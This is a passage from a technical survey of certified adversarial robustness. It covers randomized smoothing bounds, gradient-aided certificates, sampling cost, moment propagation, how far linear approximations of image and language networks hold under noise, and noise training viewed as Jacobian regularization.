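The last 90,000 copies add only about 0.01 to the radius here. They matter more when p is very close to 1. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this limit is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, even if the base classifier returns t everywhere. Raising the limit to 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and raising it to 5σ about 24 million, so larger radii require a higher noise level.

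The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too conservative because a count over n copies can produce only n + 1 different bounds. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses a random number to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. The error rate then equals α exactly, and he proves that no other interval for binomial data is tighter.

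Cohen and colleagues applied the procedure to ImageNet with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier. For each radius, the table gives the results at the best noise level they tested.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy | Certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 could change 100 pixel values by 25 steps each on the usual 255-step scale. At this radius, the 2019 result of 37 percent is well above the 22.4 percent LipNeXt reached in 2026, and the accuracy is also higher, at 57 percent compared with 41. But LipNeXt's certificate requires only one run of the network and has no sampling error. A smoothing certificate is wrong with probability up to α, so up to one in 1,000 certificates should be expected to be false.

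### What gradient information adds

The smoothing theorem uses the number of noisy copies with a wrong label but ignores where they lie. If they are on several sides of the input, no single perturbation can approach all of them, and the true radius is larger than R. The gradient of p contains some of this information. By the same integration by parts that gives the MMSE estimator's slope,

∇p(x) = E[ε · 1(f(x + ε) = t)] / σ²,

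where the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the noisy copy receives the label t and 0 otherwise. The gradient can therefore be estimated from the labels of the same noisy copies, although the label itself is a step function with no useful derivative.

Linear extrapolation with this gradient would be unsafe. In the running example with a linear base classifier, ∇p has length 0.216. If p kept falling at that rate, it would reach one half at a distance of 2.2, but the true boundary is 0.5 away. The extrapolated distance is too large because p falls slowly at first and faster near the boundary.

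Levine and colleagues and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently found the sound way to use the gradient. For a given p, ∇p is longest when the base classifier is linear. A shorter gradient rules out that worst case. The new worst case is a slab of class t between two parallel walls, with other classes on both sides. Let the walls be at distances bσ and aσ from x, with b the smaller number, and let φ be the standard Gaussian density. The two measurements determine a and b through

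Φ(b) − Φ(−a) = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σ‖∇p‖.

The certified radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(b − r) − Φ(−a − r) = ½.

The gain is largest when the gradient is zero and the two walls are equally far away. The table compares that best case with the ordinary radius at σ = 0.25.

| Top-class probability | Radius from p alone | Radius if ∇p = 0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 168% |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 51% |
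| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 28% |
| 0.977 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 6% |

The linear model of a network puts the boundary at distance m/‖g‖, so a gradient near zero implies a boundary very far away. The smoothing certificate avoids this error. Even when the gradient is exactly zero, all the errors can lie in two opposite directions, so the certified radius is only about what half the error probability would give. Levine and colleagues call this a fundamental negative result, because no certificate that uses only p and the gradient length can do better.

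Sampling error reduces the gain further. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a useful estimate of the whole gradient vector would take about 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. The certified radius requires only an upper bound on the gradient's length, which is easier to obtain than the vector. To obtain it, one can average ε · 1(f(x + ε) = t) over two separate sets of noisy copies and take the dot product of the averages. The number of samples needed grows with d in Levine and colleagues' analysis and with √d in Mohapatra and colleagues'.

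In Levine and colleagues' tests on digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, the certified radius did not increase significantly until they used 10 million samples per image. With fewer samples, it sometimes shrank, because estimating the gradient used up part of the permitted error rate. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, and the Euclidean radius increased only marginally.

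Gradient information increases the certified radius much more for other kinds of perturbation than for Euclidean ones. It changes the certified region from a ball to a shape that extends farthest in the direction in which p increases and least in the opposite direction, which limits the Euclidean radius. A perturbation confined to the red channel of an image usually cannot point in that least favourable direction, so its certified radius grows substantially. The radius also grows substantially when the limit is on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Smoothing with uniform noise still gives better results for that limit, but it performs poorly for Euclidean perturbations.

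Levine and colleagues also propose a "dipole" method, which uses the positions of the errors but needs fewer samples. It runs the base classifier on x + ε and x − ε together. If both copies are misclassified, the two errors lie on opposite sides of x, so no single perturbation can make both more likely. The required sample size does not depend explicitly on d. With a million samples, the method modestly increased the radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for images with small radii. Large radii sometimes shrank, typically by less than 1 percent.

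In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) use gradients to search for a nearby input whose certified ball encloses the original input's ball. If the nearby input is a distance s away and its ball has radius R₂, the original input is safe within a radius of R₂ − s. They report larger radii for more than 80 percent of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an average gain of 5 percent.

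However, a single enclosing ball cannot give a real gain. The slope limit means that R₂ cannot exceed R by more than s, so R₂ − s is at most R when the probabilities are exact. The reported gains must come from errors in the estimates, which used 1,000 samples on this dataset, or from two refinements of the method. One refinement combines balls on opposite sides of the input, and the other ignores perturbations that push pixels outside their valid range. The search also picks the most favourable of many estimates, so a valid certificate must divide its error rate among all the points tested.

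### The cost of sampling

The most common objection to smoothing is the computing time it requires. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours.

One reply is that most applications only need to determine whether an image is safe within some fixed radius r, not find the largest possible radius. The image is safe within r if p exceeds Φ(r/σ). When p is far from this threshold, a few hundred samples are enough to tell which side it is on. But a program cannot simply check the Clopper–Pearson bound after every sample and stop when the result is favourable, because each check adds another chance of error.

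Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. One version checks only after 2, 4, 8 and so on samples, and allows the k-th check an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the rates add up to at most α. Another version bets on the labels at odds that would be fair if p had some assumed value. If p does have that value, the probability that the bettor's money ever grows a thousandfold is at most 0.001, so the program can reject the value and stop if this happens.

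On CIFAR-10, the betting version needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was safe within a radius of 0.5, and about 2,100 for a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623 for the same two radii. The savings disappear if the user wants a precise value of p. Narrowing the interval for p to a width of 0.01 still took about 200,000 samples on average at σ = 1.

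*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) removes sampling from everyday use by training a surrogate, a second network that takes the clean image and predicts how often the base classifier would return each class under noise. The training targets are class counts from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. A separate calibration set then shows how much the surrogate tends to overestimate the top-class probability. Subtracting a fixed correction for this from every prediction gives a value below the true p for a chosen share of inputs.

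The surrogate certified nearly as many images as sampling did. On CIFAR-10, it classified 70.3 percent of images correctly with a positive radius, compared with 70.9 percent for sampling with 10,000 samples per image. The difference was at most 0.84 percentage points across the four datasets tested. Preparing the training targets takes as much computation as certifying the entire training set, so the method saves computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 uses. Compared with adaptive sampling, it breaks even after about 165,000 to 425,000 uses.

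This guarantee is weaker than the usual one. Park and colleagues' main comparison allows a failure rate of 25 percent for all methods, rather than the customary 0.1 percent. In ordinary smoothing, a failure comes from an unlucky draw of noise, and the stated rate applies to each input separately. The surrogate's failure rate is instead an average over inputs that resemble the calibration set, so it can fail on some images every time. An attacker can look for such images, and an altered image no longer comes from the distribution that the calibration assumed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when the inputs change and recommend monitoring or recalibration.

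### Training with noise and choosing σ

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if that classifier can classify noisy images accurately. At moderate noise levels, noisy photographs look unlike anything in an ordinary training set. A network trained only on clean images may label them almost at random, and the procedure then abstains or certifies the wrong class. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images, which also changes the network's local behaviour. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) criticizes all existing methods for speeding up certification for depending on such training.

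Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by passing each noisy copy of the input through a denoiser, a program that removes noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier in the theorem, so the certificate needs no new proof. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that using diffusion models, which are normally used to generate images, as denoisers has produced the best certified accuracy at small radii. The denoiser still has to be trained on noise, but someone else may already have trained it.

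No single noise level suits all images. Raising σ allows a larger certified radius but destroys detail, and in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results accuracy falls from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1. Choosing the best σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, because the theorem assumes the same σ throughout the certified ball, and a small perturbation might change the chosen σ and therefore the smoothed classifier.

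Sun and colleagues prove that σ can vary between images as long as it is constant within each certified ball. To guarantee this, they also smooth the choice of σ. A first smoothed classifier selects one of several noise levels and certifies a radius within which the selection stays the same. A second one classifies the image at that noise level and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each stage receives half of the permitted error rate. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy by a relative 16 to 20 percent over earlier input-dependent methods at radii between 0.5 and 1, but inference required about 60 percent more computation than ordinary smoothing.

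### The guarantee covers the vote

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The base network may change its label after a tiny perturbation even when the smoothed classifier has a large certified radius. Anyone who certifies an image by smoothing but then classifies it with a single run of the base network gets no protection from the certificate.

Every prediction from the smoothed classifier requires a vote over noisy copies of the input, but the vote can be much smaller than the one needed for a certificate. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds and reached 65 percent accuracy. The program abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12 percent of images with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius R, which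 may reduce the top-class probability to just above one half. The smoothed classifier is still correct there, but a small vote will usually abstain.

For random noise, the counts do describe the original network. If the network also labels the clean image t, then p is the network's survival probability, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on p is a valid noise certificate for the network. An analyst who only wants to know how sensor noise affects an existing network therefore needs neither the smoothed classifier nor the formula for R.

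## How far linearity reaches compared with the noise

Sampling can estimate the survival probability of any network, linear or not, so the linear model is useful only where it gives nearly the same answer with less computation. Whether it does depends on how far the network departs from linearity over the distance the noise covers.

### Curvature shifts the average margin

For a smooth network, the leading errors come from the next term of the Taylor series:

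m(x + ε) ≈ m + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε,

where H is the margin's Hessian at x. The eigenvectors of H are d perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature hᵢ. If εᵢ is the noise along direction i, the last term equals ½ Σ hᵢεᵢ². Each εᵢ is an independent Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, so εᵢ² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. The curvature term therefore has mean

½σ² tr H

and standard deviation

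σ²‖H‖_F / √2.

The trace tr H is the sum of the curvatures, and the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. Reversing the noise changes the sign of gᵀε but leaves the curvature term unchanged, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add.

The linear model omits both the shift in the mean and the extra spread. It predicts a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, so it is accurate only if both errors are small by comparison:

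σ|tr H| ≪ 2‖g‖ and σ‖H‖_F ≪ √2‖g‖.

Suppose the margin in the running example has a curvature of −0.01 in each of the 3,072 directions. (This matches the −0.005 in the earlier example, because the matrix A in Han and colleagues' bound is half the Hessian.) Over a step of 0.5 along the gradient, the full distance to the linear model's boundary, curvature changes the margin by only ½ × 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.001. Noise at σ = 0.25 typically moves the input by only 0.25 in each direction, but in all 3,072 directions at once. Curvature then lowers the average margin by about 0.0003 per direction, or 0.96 in total, and the survival probability falls from 0.977 to about 0.85.

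How the curvature is distributed over the directions also matters, as the table shows for the same m, ‖g‖ and σ.

| Curvature | Shift in mean margin | Added spread | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.977 |
| −0.01 in every direction | −0.96 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| −0.01 in half the directions, +0.01 in the rest | 0 | 0.02 | 0.977 |
| −30.72 in one direction perpendicular to the gradient | −0.96 | 1.36 | 0.80 |

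Curvatures of opposite sign cancel in the trace, so a network can curve in every direction and still have an accurate linear model under noise. If the curvatures share a sign, the shift in the mean margin can be up to √(d/2) times the added spread, or 39 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The linear estimate stays within one percentage point here only if the mean margin falls by at most 0.16, which limits the average curvature to about −0.0017 per direction. The MMSE estimator accounts for this shift, unlike the Taylor estimator.

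The error grows quickly as noise increases. At σ = 0.5, the same uniform curvature lowers the mean margin by 3.84, to −1.84. The true survival probability is then 0.18, while the linear model predicts 0.84.

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, prove a general version of this result for networks with bounded derivatives up to the fourth order. They measure the error of a Gaussian approximation by how much the averages of smooth test functions differ between it and the true output distribution. For small σ, the error of the linearized Gaussian generally shrinks as σ² because it omits the shift in the mean, while the error of a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance shrinks as σ⁴.

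### Units that switch on under noise

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero at almost every input x, so the second-order formula evaluated at x would give an error of zero. ReLU networks therefore need a different analysis. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes the activation regions as polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. The network's gradient changes only at these faces, where a unit switches on or off.

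Consider one unit in the first hidden layer, and let s be the standard deviation of its input under noise. If its input averages half a standard deviation below zero, the unit is off at the clean image. Its output and slope there are both zero, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian. But noise switches it on in 31 percent of noisy copies. For a Gaussian input with mean μ, the average output of a ReLU is

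μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. With μ = −0.5s, this comes to 0.2s. The output's standard deviation is 0.41s, which the linear model also puts at zero.

The linear model also underestimates the average output of a unit whose input averages half a standard deviation (0.5s) above zero. It predicts 0.5s, but the true average is 0.7s, again 0.2s higher, because the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This error is largest, at 0.4s, when the input averages exactly zero. It falls to 0.08s when the average is one standard deviation from zero and to 0.01s when it is two.

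The excess is never negative, so whether it raises or lowers the margin depends on the weights that follow. Suppose 1,000 units like the first one have s = 0.1 and each enters the margin with weight −0.05. Their excesses together lower the average margin by about 1, which is half the clean margin in the running example. If the weights had the same size but random signs, the typical shift would be only 0.03. The signs of the outgoing weights play the same role as the signs of the curvatures in a smooth network.

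### Carrying the mean and covariance through each layer

Moment propagation keeps the average output of units that are off at the clean input. It starts with the mean and covariance of the noisy input and updates them one layer at a time. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give the following procedure:

1. Multiply the mean by the layer's weight matrix W and add the layer's constants.
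2. Replace the covariance Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat the result as Gaussian, and compute the mean and covariance after the activation function.

The first two steps are exact. For a ReLU, the third step uses the formula above for the mean. The covariance between two units is harder to compute, and Wright and colleagues derive an infinite series for it in powers of the correlation between the units' inputs. The leading term is the covariance of those inputs multiplied by Φ(μ/s) for each unit, which is the share of noisy copies in which that unit is on. The linear model replaces each Φ(μ/s) with the unit's slope at the clean input, which is either 0 or 1.

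The series converges quickly. For pairs of ReLUs whose inputs have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An earlier approximation had an error of up to 0.116.

Wright and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a convolutional MNIST network, using 75,000 noisy copies of each image as the reference. For each of the ten scores, the sampled mean was on average within 0.1 percent of the predicted one, and the sampled variance within 1 percent. With an earlier method, which replaces the network with a simpler piecewise-linear one, the sampled variances were 38 to 73 percent larger than predicted.

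Two papers from 2026 removed the need for a series. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, give closed formulas for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, using only the one- and two-dimensional Gaussian distribution functions. They checked the formulas against sampling on a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. The difference between the two shrank as one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if sampling is the only source of error.

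Kuang and Lin derive closed formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers). They also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. In tests on random networks with large input noise, linearization's error was typically about 340 times that of moment matching. With small noise, moment matching was still more accurate in all 32 cases where linearization gave a finite result.

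Petersen and colleagues, however, found that linearization overlapped the true distribution better than moment matching did on their four-layer network. Kuang and Lin instead measured the distance to the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, which favours a method designed to reproduce those two quantities. For survival against one rival, a correct mean matters a great deal, since an error in it moves the whole distribution of the margin towards or away from zero.

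The third step of the procedure assumes that each layer's input is Gaussian. This is true for the first hidden layer if the noise is Gaussian. Later layers receive weighted sums of ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian, although a sum of many weakly dependent terms is often close to Gaussian. Wright and colleagues call this justification loose, and Thompson and McCrory note that the assumption is only an approximation beyond the first hidden layer.

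Kuang and Lin construct a small network in which the Gaussian assumption fails. Its hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and its final unit outputs a number α if the hidden value exceeds 3 and zero otherwise, so the true output is always zero. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. The predicted average output is therefore 0.023α, and the error grows without limit as α increases. Moment propagation through several layers is thus an estimate, like the linear model, and cannot serve as a certificate without a separate bound on its error.

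It is also slower than the linear model. For a fully connected layer with n units, updating the covariance takes on the order of n³ operations, whereas running N noisy copies takes Nn², so sampling takes less computation unless N is larger than n. The first layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 output 65,536 numbers per image, and their full covariance matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. Kuang and Lin also note that their derivation does not cover softmax, which attention layers use, so the exact formulas do not yet apply to a complete transformer.

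### Activation regions in trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest boundary of their activation regions at various stages of training. This distance is roughly proportional to one over the number of neurons, which agrees with their theory, but it varies by many orders of magnitude between inputs. It grows and then shrinks during training. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same pattern around both training and test data.

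Noise at σ = 0.25 therefore almost always leaves the clean input's activation region in a network of realistic size. The linear model can still be accurate, because crossing one face changes the slope of only one unit. Its accuracy depends on how many units switch and whether their effects cancel. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions, so a network can stay nearly linear across many of them.

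Some measurements support this. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested a linear estimate of how far an input must move along the gradient for the output to reach a given value, using ReLU networks with ten inputs. The estimate was typically accurate even for the smallest network, with 938 parameters, and improved up to the largest, with 6.4 million. But moving straight along the gradient, like the step of 0.5 in the running example, does not add up curvature over many directions, and there are few directions in a space of ten inputs.

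### The linear regime of image encoders

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how far the Jacobian's prediction holds for modern image encoders, including transformers. An encoder turns an image into a list of features called an embedding, and a classifier usually computes its scores from these features with one final linear layer. They perturbed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs along 2,048 random directions and compared the change in the embedding with the linear prediction. In high dimensions, random directions scaled to a fixed length are nearly the same as Gaussian noise.

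The departure scale is the smallest perturbation at which the prediction fails by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the prediction fails when the mean squared size of the true change is below 90 percent or above 111 percent of the predicted value, or when the average cosine of the angle between the true and predicted changes is below 0.9. The scale is in gray levels, where one gray level is a typical change of 1/255 per pixel value. Noise at σ = 0.25 is about 64 gray levels.

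| Encoder | Type | Median departure scale (gray levels) | Equivalent σ | σ = 0.25 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 1,300 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 530 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 430 |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 0.16 | 0.0006 | 400 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | transformer | 0.31 | 0.0012 | 210 |

Storing an image with 8 bits per colour introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels, which is larger than the departure scale of every trained encoder tested except DINOv2. With a looser tolerance of 50 percent, the median departure scale is still only 0.17 gray levels for CLIP, and even for DINOv2 it is only 1.23. The range is also short for smoother perturbations, with median scales between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels in the three encoders tested with them.

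The departure scale also roughly indicates the curvature. At a cosine of 0.9, the part of the change perpendicular to the prediction is about half as large as the part along it. For ResNet-50, where the cosine is usually the first of the two measures to fail, nonlinear effects are therefore comparable to linear ones at σ = 0.0006. In the running example with uniform curvature, nonlinear and linear effects become comparable only at σ = 0.25.

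Beyond the departure scale, the embedding at first moves farther than predicted. The mean squared change peaks at 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50 and 8 times for CLIP, at perturbations between 0.66 and 3.7 gray levels, then falls below the prediction somewhere between 4 and 20 gray levels. So at σ = 0.25, the linear model overestimates how far the embedding moves. It also predicts the direction poorly, since the median cosine drops below one half by 1.7 gray levels in every encoder.

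Linearity fails at even smaller perturbations along the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest change. In every trained encoder, at least 90 percent of images had a departure scale below 0.1 gray levels in that direction. At about one gray level, the squared change was at most 3.2 percent of the prediction.

The linear model is more accurate over the short steps that reach the decision boundary. The DeepFool attack repeatedly moves an image to where the linear model predicts the nearest boundary, overshooting by 2 percent. On four ImageNet classifiers, the median first step was only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, and the score difference typically changed by 66 to 94 percent of the predicted amount. This was usually too little to change the label, which changed after the first step for only 8.5 to 39.4 percent of images. If the classifiers were exactly linear, the first step would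 have changed the label for every image.

### Why class probabilities can still look accurate

These results seem to contradict the test by Petersen and colleagues, in which the linear model predicted the class probabilities of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an average error of 0.0007 at σ = 0.01. That noise level is 2.6 gray levels, well beyond the departure scales in the table. Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and its response exceeded the linear prediction by more than the 10 percent tolerance on 85 percent of test images.

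Both findings can be true because a class probability depends only on whether the margins stay positive. Suppose the linear model puts the mean margin six standard deviations above zero, but the correct figure is three. The predicted survival probability is then practically 1 and the true one is 0.9987, so a twofold error in the ratio changes the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the linear model predicts two standard deviations and the correct figure is one, the probability is off by 14 percentage points. At low noise, most test images have large margins relative to the noise, which keeps the average error small. The error is larger for the few images near the boundary, which fits the large variation between images that Petersen and colleagues found.

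A low average error in class probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the network is nearly linear. It does justify using the linear model to identify images that are far from any change of label. The measurements on encoders suggest that the linear model may be unreliable for images close to the boundary, where an estimate of the survival probability is most informative.

### Transformers that process language

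Language models take discrete words as input, so noise usually enters through their internal vectors. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a linear map that reproduces a model's output almost exactly for a given text. The map differs from the ordinary Jacobian because it treats some input-dependent parts of the network as constants. It is valid only at that input, and the map for a nearby input is very different, which the paper attributes to strong curvature.

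*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) is more favourable to linearization. It compares the Jacobians of individual layers across texts and finds that a few directions dominate each Jacobian, with similar singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) from text to text. Linear models of each layer were accurate enough for a controller to steer the language model's internal activity. But the controller can correct errors after every layer, whereas in a prediction of the final output, each layer's error passes through all the later layers.

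### Linearized moments at large noise

The strongest evidence that linearization works well beyond small noise comes from Diamzon and Venturi, in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*. Their networks do not classify images. Each one approximates an operator, a rule that turns one function f into another function g:

g(y) = ∫ [f(x)y + f(x)f′(x) sin(πy²) cos(x)] dx,

with x running from −1 to 1. The network receives the values of f at 31 points and returns the values of g at 31 points. It has 1, 5 or 20 hidden layers of 64 leaky ReLU units.

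They added independent uniform noise between −β and β to each input and compared the linear model with 100,000 sampled runs. At β = 1.5 (a standard deviation of 0.87), the predicted correlations between outputs differed from the sampled ones by at most 0.05. For one pair, the linear model gave −0.89 and sampling gave −0.84. They report that the means and variances also agreed closely. The distributions' shapes began to differ slightly at β = 1, with some tails heavier than predicted. When they trained the networks on a linear operator instead, the agreement was excellent even at β = 2, as expected if the networks had learned to be nearly linear.

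Diamzon and Venturi attribute the accuracy to the way errors pass through the layers. When noise changes the sign of a unit's input, the linear model's error for that unit nearly equals the distance by which the input has passed zero. They argue that these errors tend to cancel in deep networks, and they plot an error that shrinks as layers are added. However, the plotted error includes only the error that arises in the last hidden layer. It omits errors from earlier layers, which also reach the output through the linear part of the last hidden layer. It is therefore uncertain whether depth improves accuracy, although direct comparisons with sampling do show good agreement for 20 layers.

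The choice of operator also matters. It is exactly quadratic in f, so the second-order analysis applies to it at any noise level. If z is the noise added to f, the mean of g(y) can shift only through the average of

∫ z(x)z′(x) cos(x) dx.

Reversing z from left to right changes the sign of this integral, and the reversed noise is just as likely as the original, so the integral averages to zero. To the extent that the network reproduces the operator, its outputs have no mean shift at any noise level. This experiment therefore does not test mean shift, which was the most damaging error in the running example.

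A CIFAR-10 classifier also has 99 times as many inputs as these networks, so the mean shift would be 99 times as large if the curvature in each direction were the same. The operator networks were trained on a million examples whose input values were independent Gaussian numbers, so noisy inputs resemble their training data, but noisy photographs don't resemble the training data of ordinary image classifiers. Finally, a classifier's scores have to change sharply between classes, whereas the operator changes smoothly with f.

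### When the errors accumulate

Adams and Venturi extended the method to networks that predict how a system changes over time by feeding each output back in as the next input. In one test, they used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection in which small differences grow roughly exponentially. They started with an uncertainty of 0.001 in each variable and a small uncertainty in the network's weights. A single linearized Gaussian at first overestimated the variance and then became unstable after about 200 steps, when sampling showed a far smaller spread.

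A linear model overestimates the effect of large noise because its output is unbounded, while the true system's output stays within a bounded region. Kuang and Lin give the simplest case, a network that outputs the sine of its input. With noise of standard deviation 2 around zero, the linear model predicts a variance of 4. The true variance is about 0.5, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. Large perturbations also move the image encoders' embeddings less than the Jacobian predicts.

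Adams and Venturi solved the problem by replacing the single linear model with many. They represented the uncertainty with 1,000 points, each with its own Jacobian and small Gaussian. Every 20 steps, they drew new points from these Gaussians and reset the spread around each point to zero. The results closely matched sampling for about 500 steps, and as few as 100 points gave comparable results. If they waited too long between resets, the local Gaussians grew beyond the range where the linear model was accurate.

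They also applied the method to a chaotic system with 200 variables. With 100 points, it tracked the mean and the early growth of the variance over 500 steps, but the run took about 13 hours. The uncertain weights caused most of the difficulty, because the covariances between the system's variables and the network's 300,000 parameters alone needed about 48 gigabytes of memory. An analysis of input noise with fixed weights would not need these covariances, but it would still need a separate Jacobian for each point.

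## Whether training makes networks linear enough

A linear model that fails on an ordinary network at σ = 0.25 might still work on a network trained to respond more smoothly. Han and colleagues' gradient penalty kept their estimators accurate at higher noise levels, and randomized smoothing already needs base classifiers trained on noisy images. Such training makes the scores change less under noise, but the linear model needs a gradient that stays nearly the same wherever the noise moves the input.

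### Noise training as a Jacobian penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when a network trains on inputs with a little noise added. Take a single output y, a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of y at x. Replacing y with its second-order Taylor expansion and averaging the squared error over the noise gives, up to terms in σ²,

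½(y − t)² + ½σ²‖g‖² + ½σ²(y − t) tr H.

In Bishop's printed formula the last term is half as large, which does not affect the conclusion. The middle term penalizes the slope. Summed over all outputs, it is ½σ² times the sum of the squared Jacobian entries. The last term contains second derivatives and has no lower bound, so it would make a poor training objective on its own.

Bishop's main result is that the second-derivative term drops out at the minimum, to order σ². Under squared error, the best output at x is the average target for that input, and adding noise shifts the best output from that average by only order σ². The average of y − t is therefore of order σ², and the whole term is of order σ⁴. This holds even if individual targets lie far from the output, because only their average matters. To order σ², training with noise and training on clean inputs with a Jacobian penalty lead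 to the same network, provided that the network is flexible enough and the training set is large.

The equivalence weakens as σ grows. Suppose the output is the margin of the running example, with a curvature of −0.01 in every direction. At σ = 0.25, the slope contributes σ²‖g‖² = 1 to the mean squared change in the output, and the curvature adds 0.92, the square of the 0.96 shift in the average margin. The Jacobian penalty omits the curvature's contribution, which would be less than 1 percent of the slope's at σ = 0.025.

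For any σ, the average squared error equals the squared distance between the average output and the target, plus the variance of the output. Training with large noise therefore moves the average output towards the target and reduces the variance. The variance is at least σ² times the squared length of the average gradient, which the MMSE estimator uses as its slope, so this training limits that slope more directly than it limits the Jacobian at the clean input.

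Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p given to the correct class. For two classes, Bishop's penalty then becomes ½σ²p(1 − p)‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the margin. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the network becomes confident. Multiplying all scores in the running example by ten leaves every decision unchanged but cuts the penalty from 0.05 to one ten-millionth. The rescaled network's true average loss at σ = 0.25 is about 0.09, because it now gives high confidence to the wrong class on the 2.3 percent of noisy copies that change class. The small-noise formula can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of the penalty from training at certification noise levels, even when the margin is exactly linear.

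### A small gradient and a constant gradient

Two example margins, 2 − 4s and 2 − 8s², depend only on the distance s moved along one direction. The first is the margin of the running example with a linear classifier. Its gradient is large but constant, so the linear model is exact. The second has zero gradient at the clean input, so the linear model puts the boundary infinitely far away and gives a survival probability of 1. The actual boundaries are at s = ±0.5, and the survival probability at σ = 0.25 is 0.954.

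A penalty on the gradient at the clean input favours 2 − 8s², for which the linear model is wrong. Goodfellow built his staircase to have uninformative gradients, but training can produce gradient masking unintentionally. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) warn in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that a network with small gradients may still be vulnerable to small perturbations.

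They penalized curvature instead. Some earlier work had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, but they found that adversarial training makes the loss around each image much more linear. To test whether low curvature itself makes a network robust, they designed a penalty that reduces it without training on attacked images. It starts from the fact that the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z is the sum of the squared curvatures, where H is now the Hessian of the loss ℓ. The product Hz is approximately the change in the gradient over a short step along z, divided by the length of the step. Their method, CURE, therefore adds

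‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss, where h is the step length. Rather than drawing z at random, they take the signs of the gradient's entries and scale them to unit length, because the loss tends to curve most strongly near the gradient's direction.

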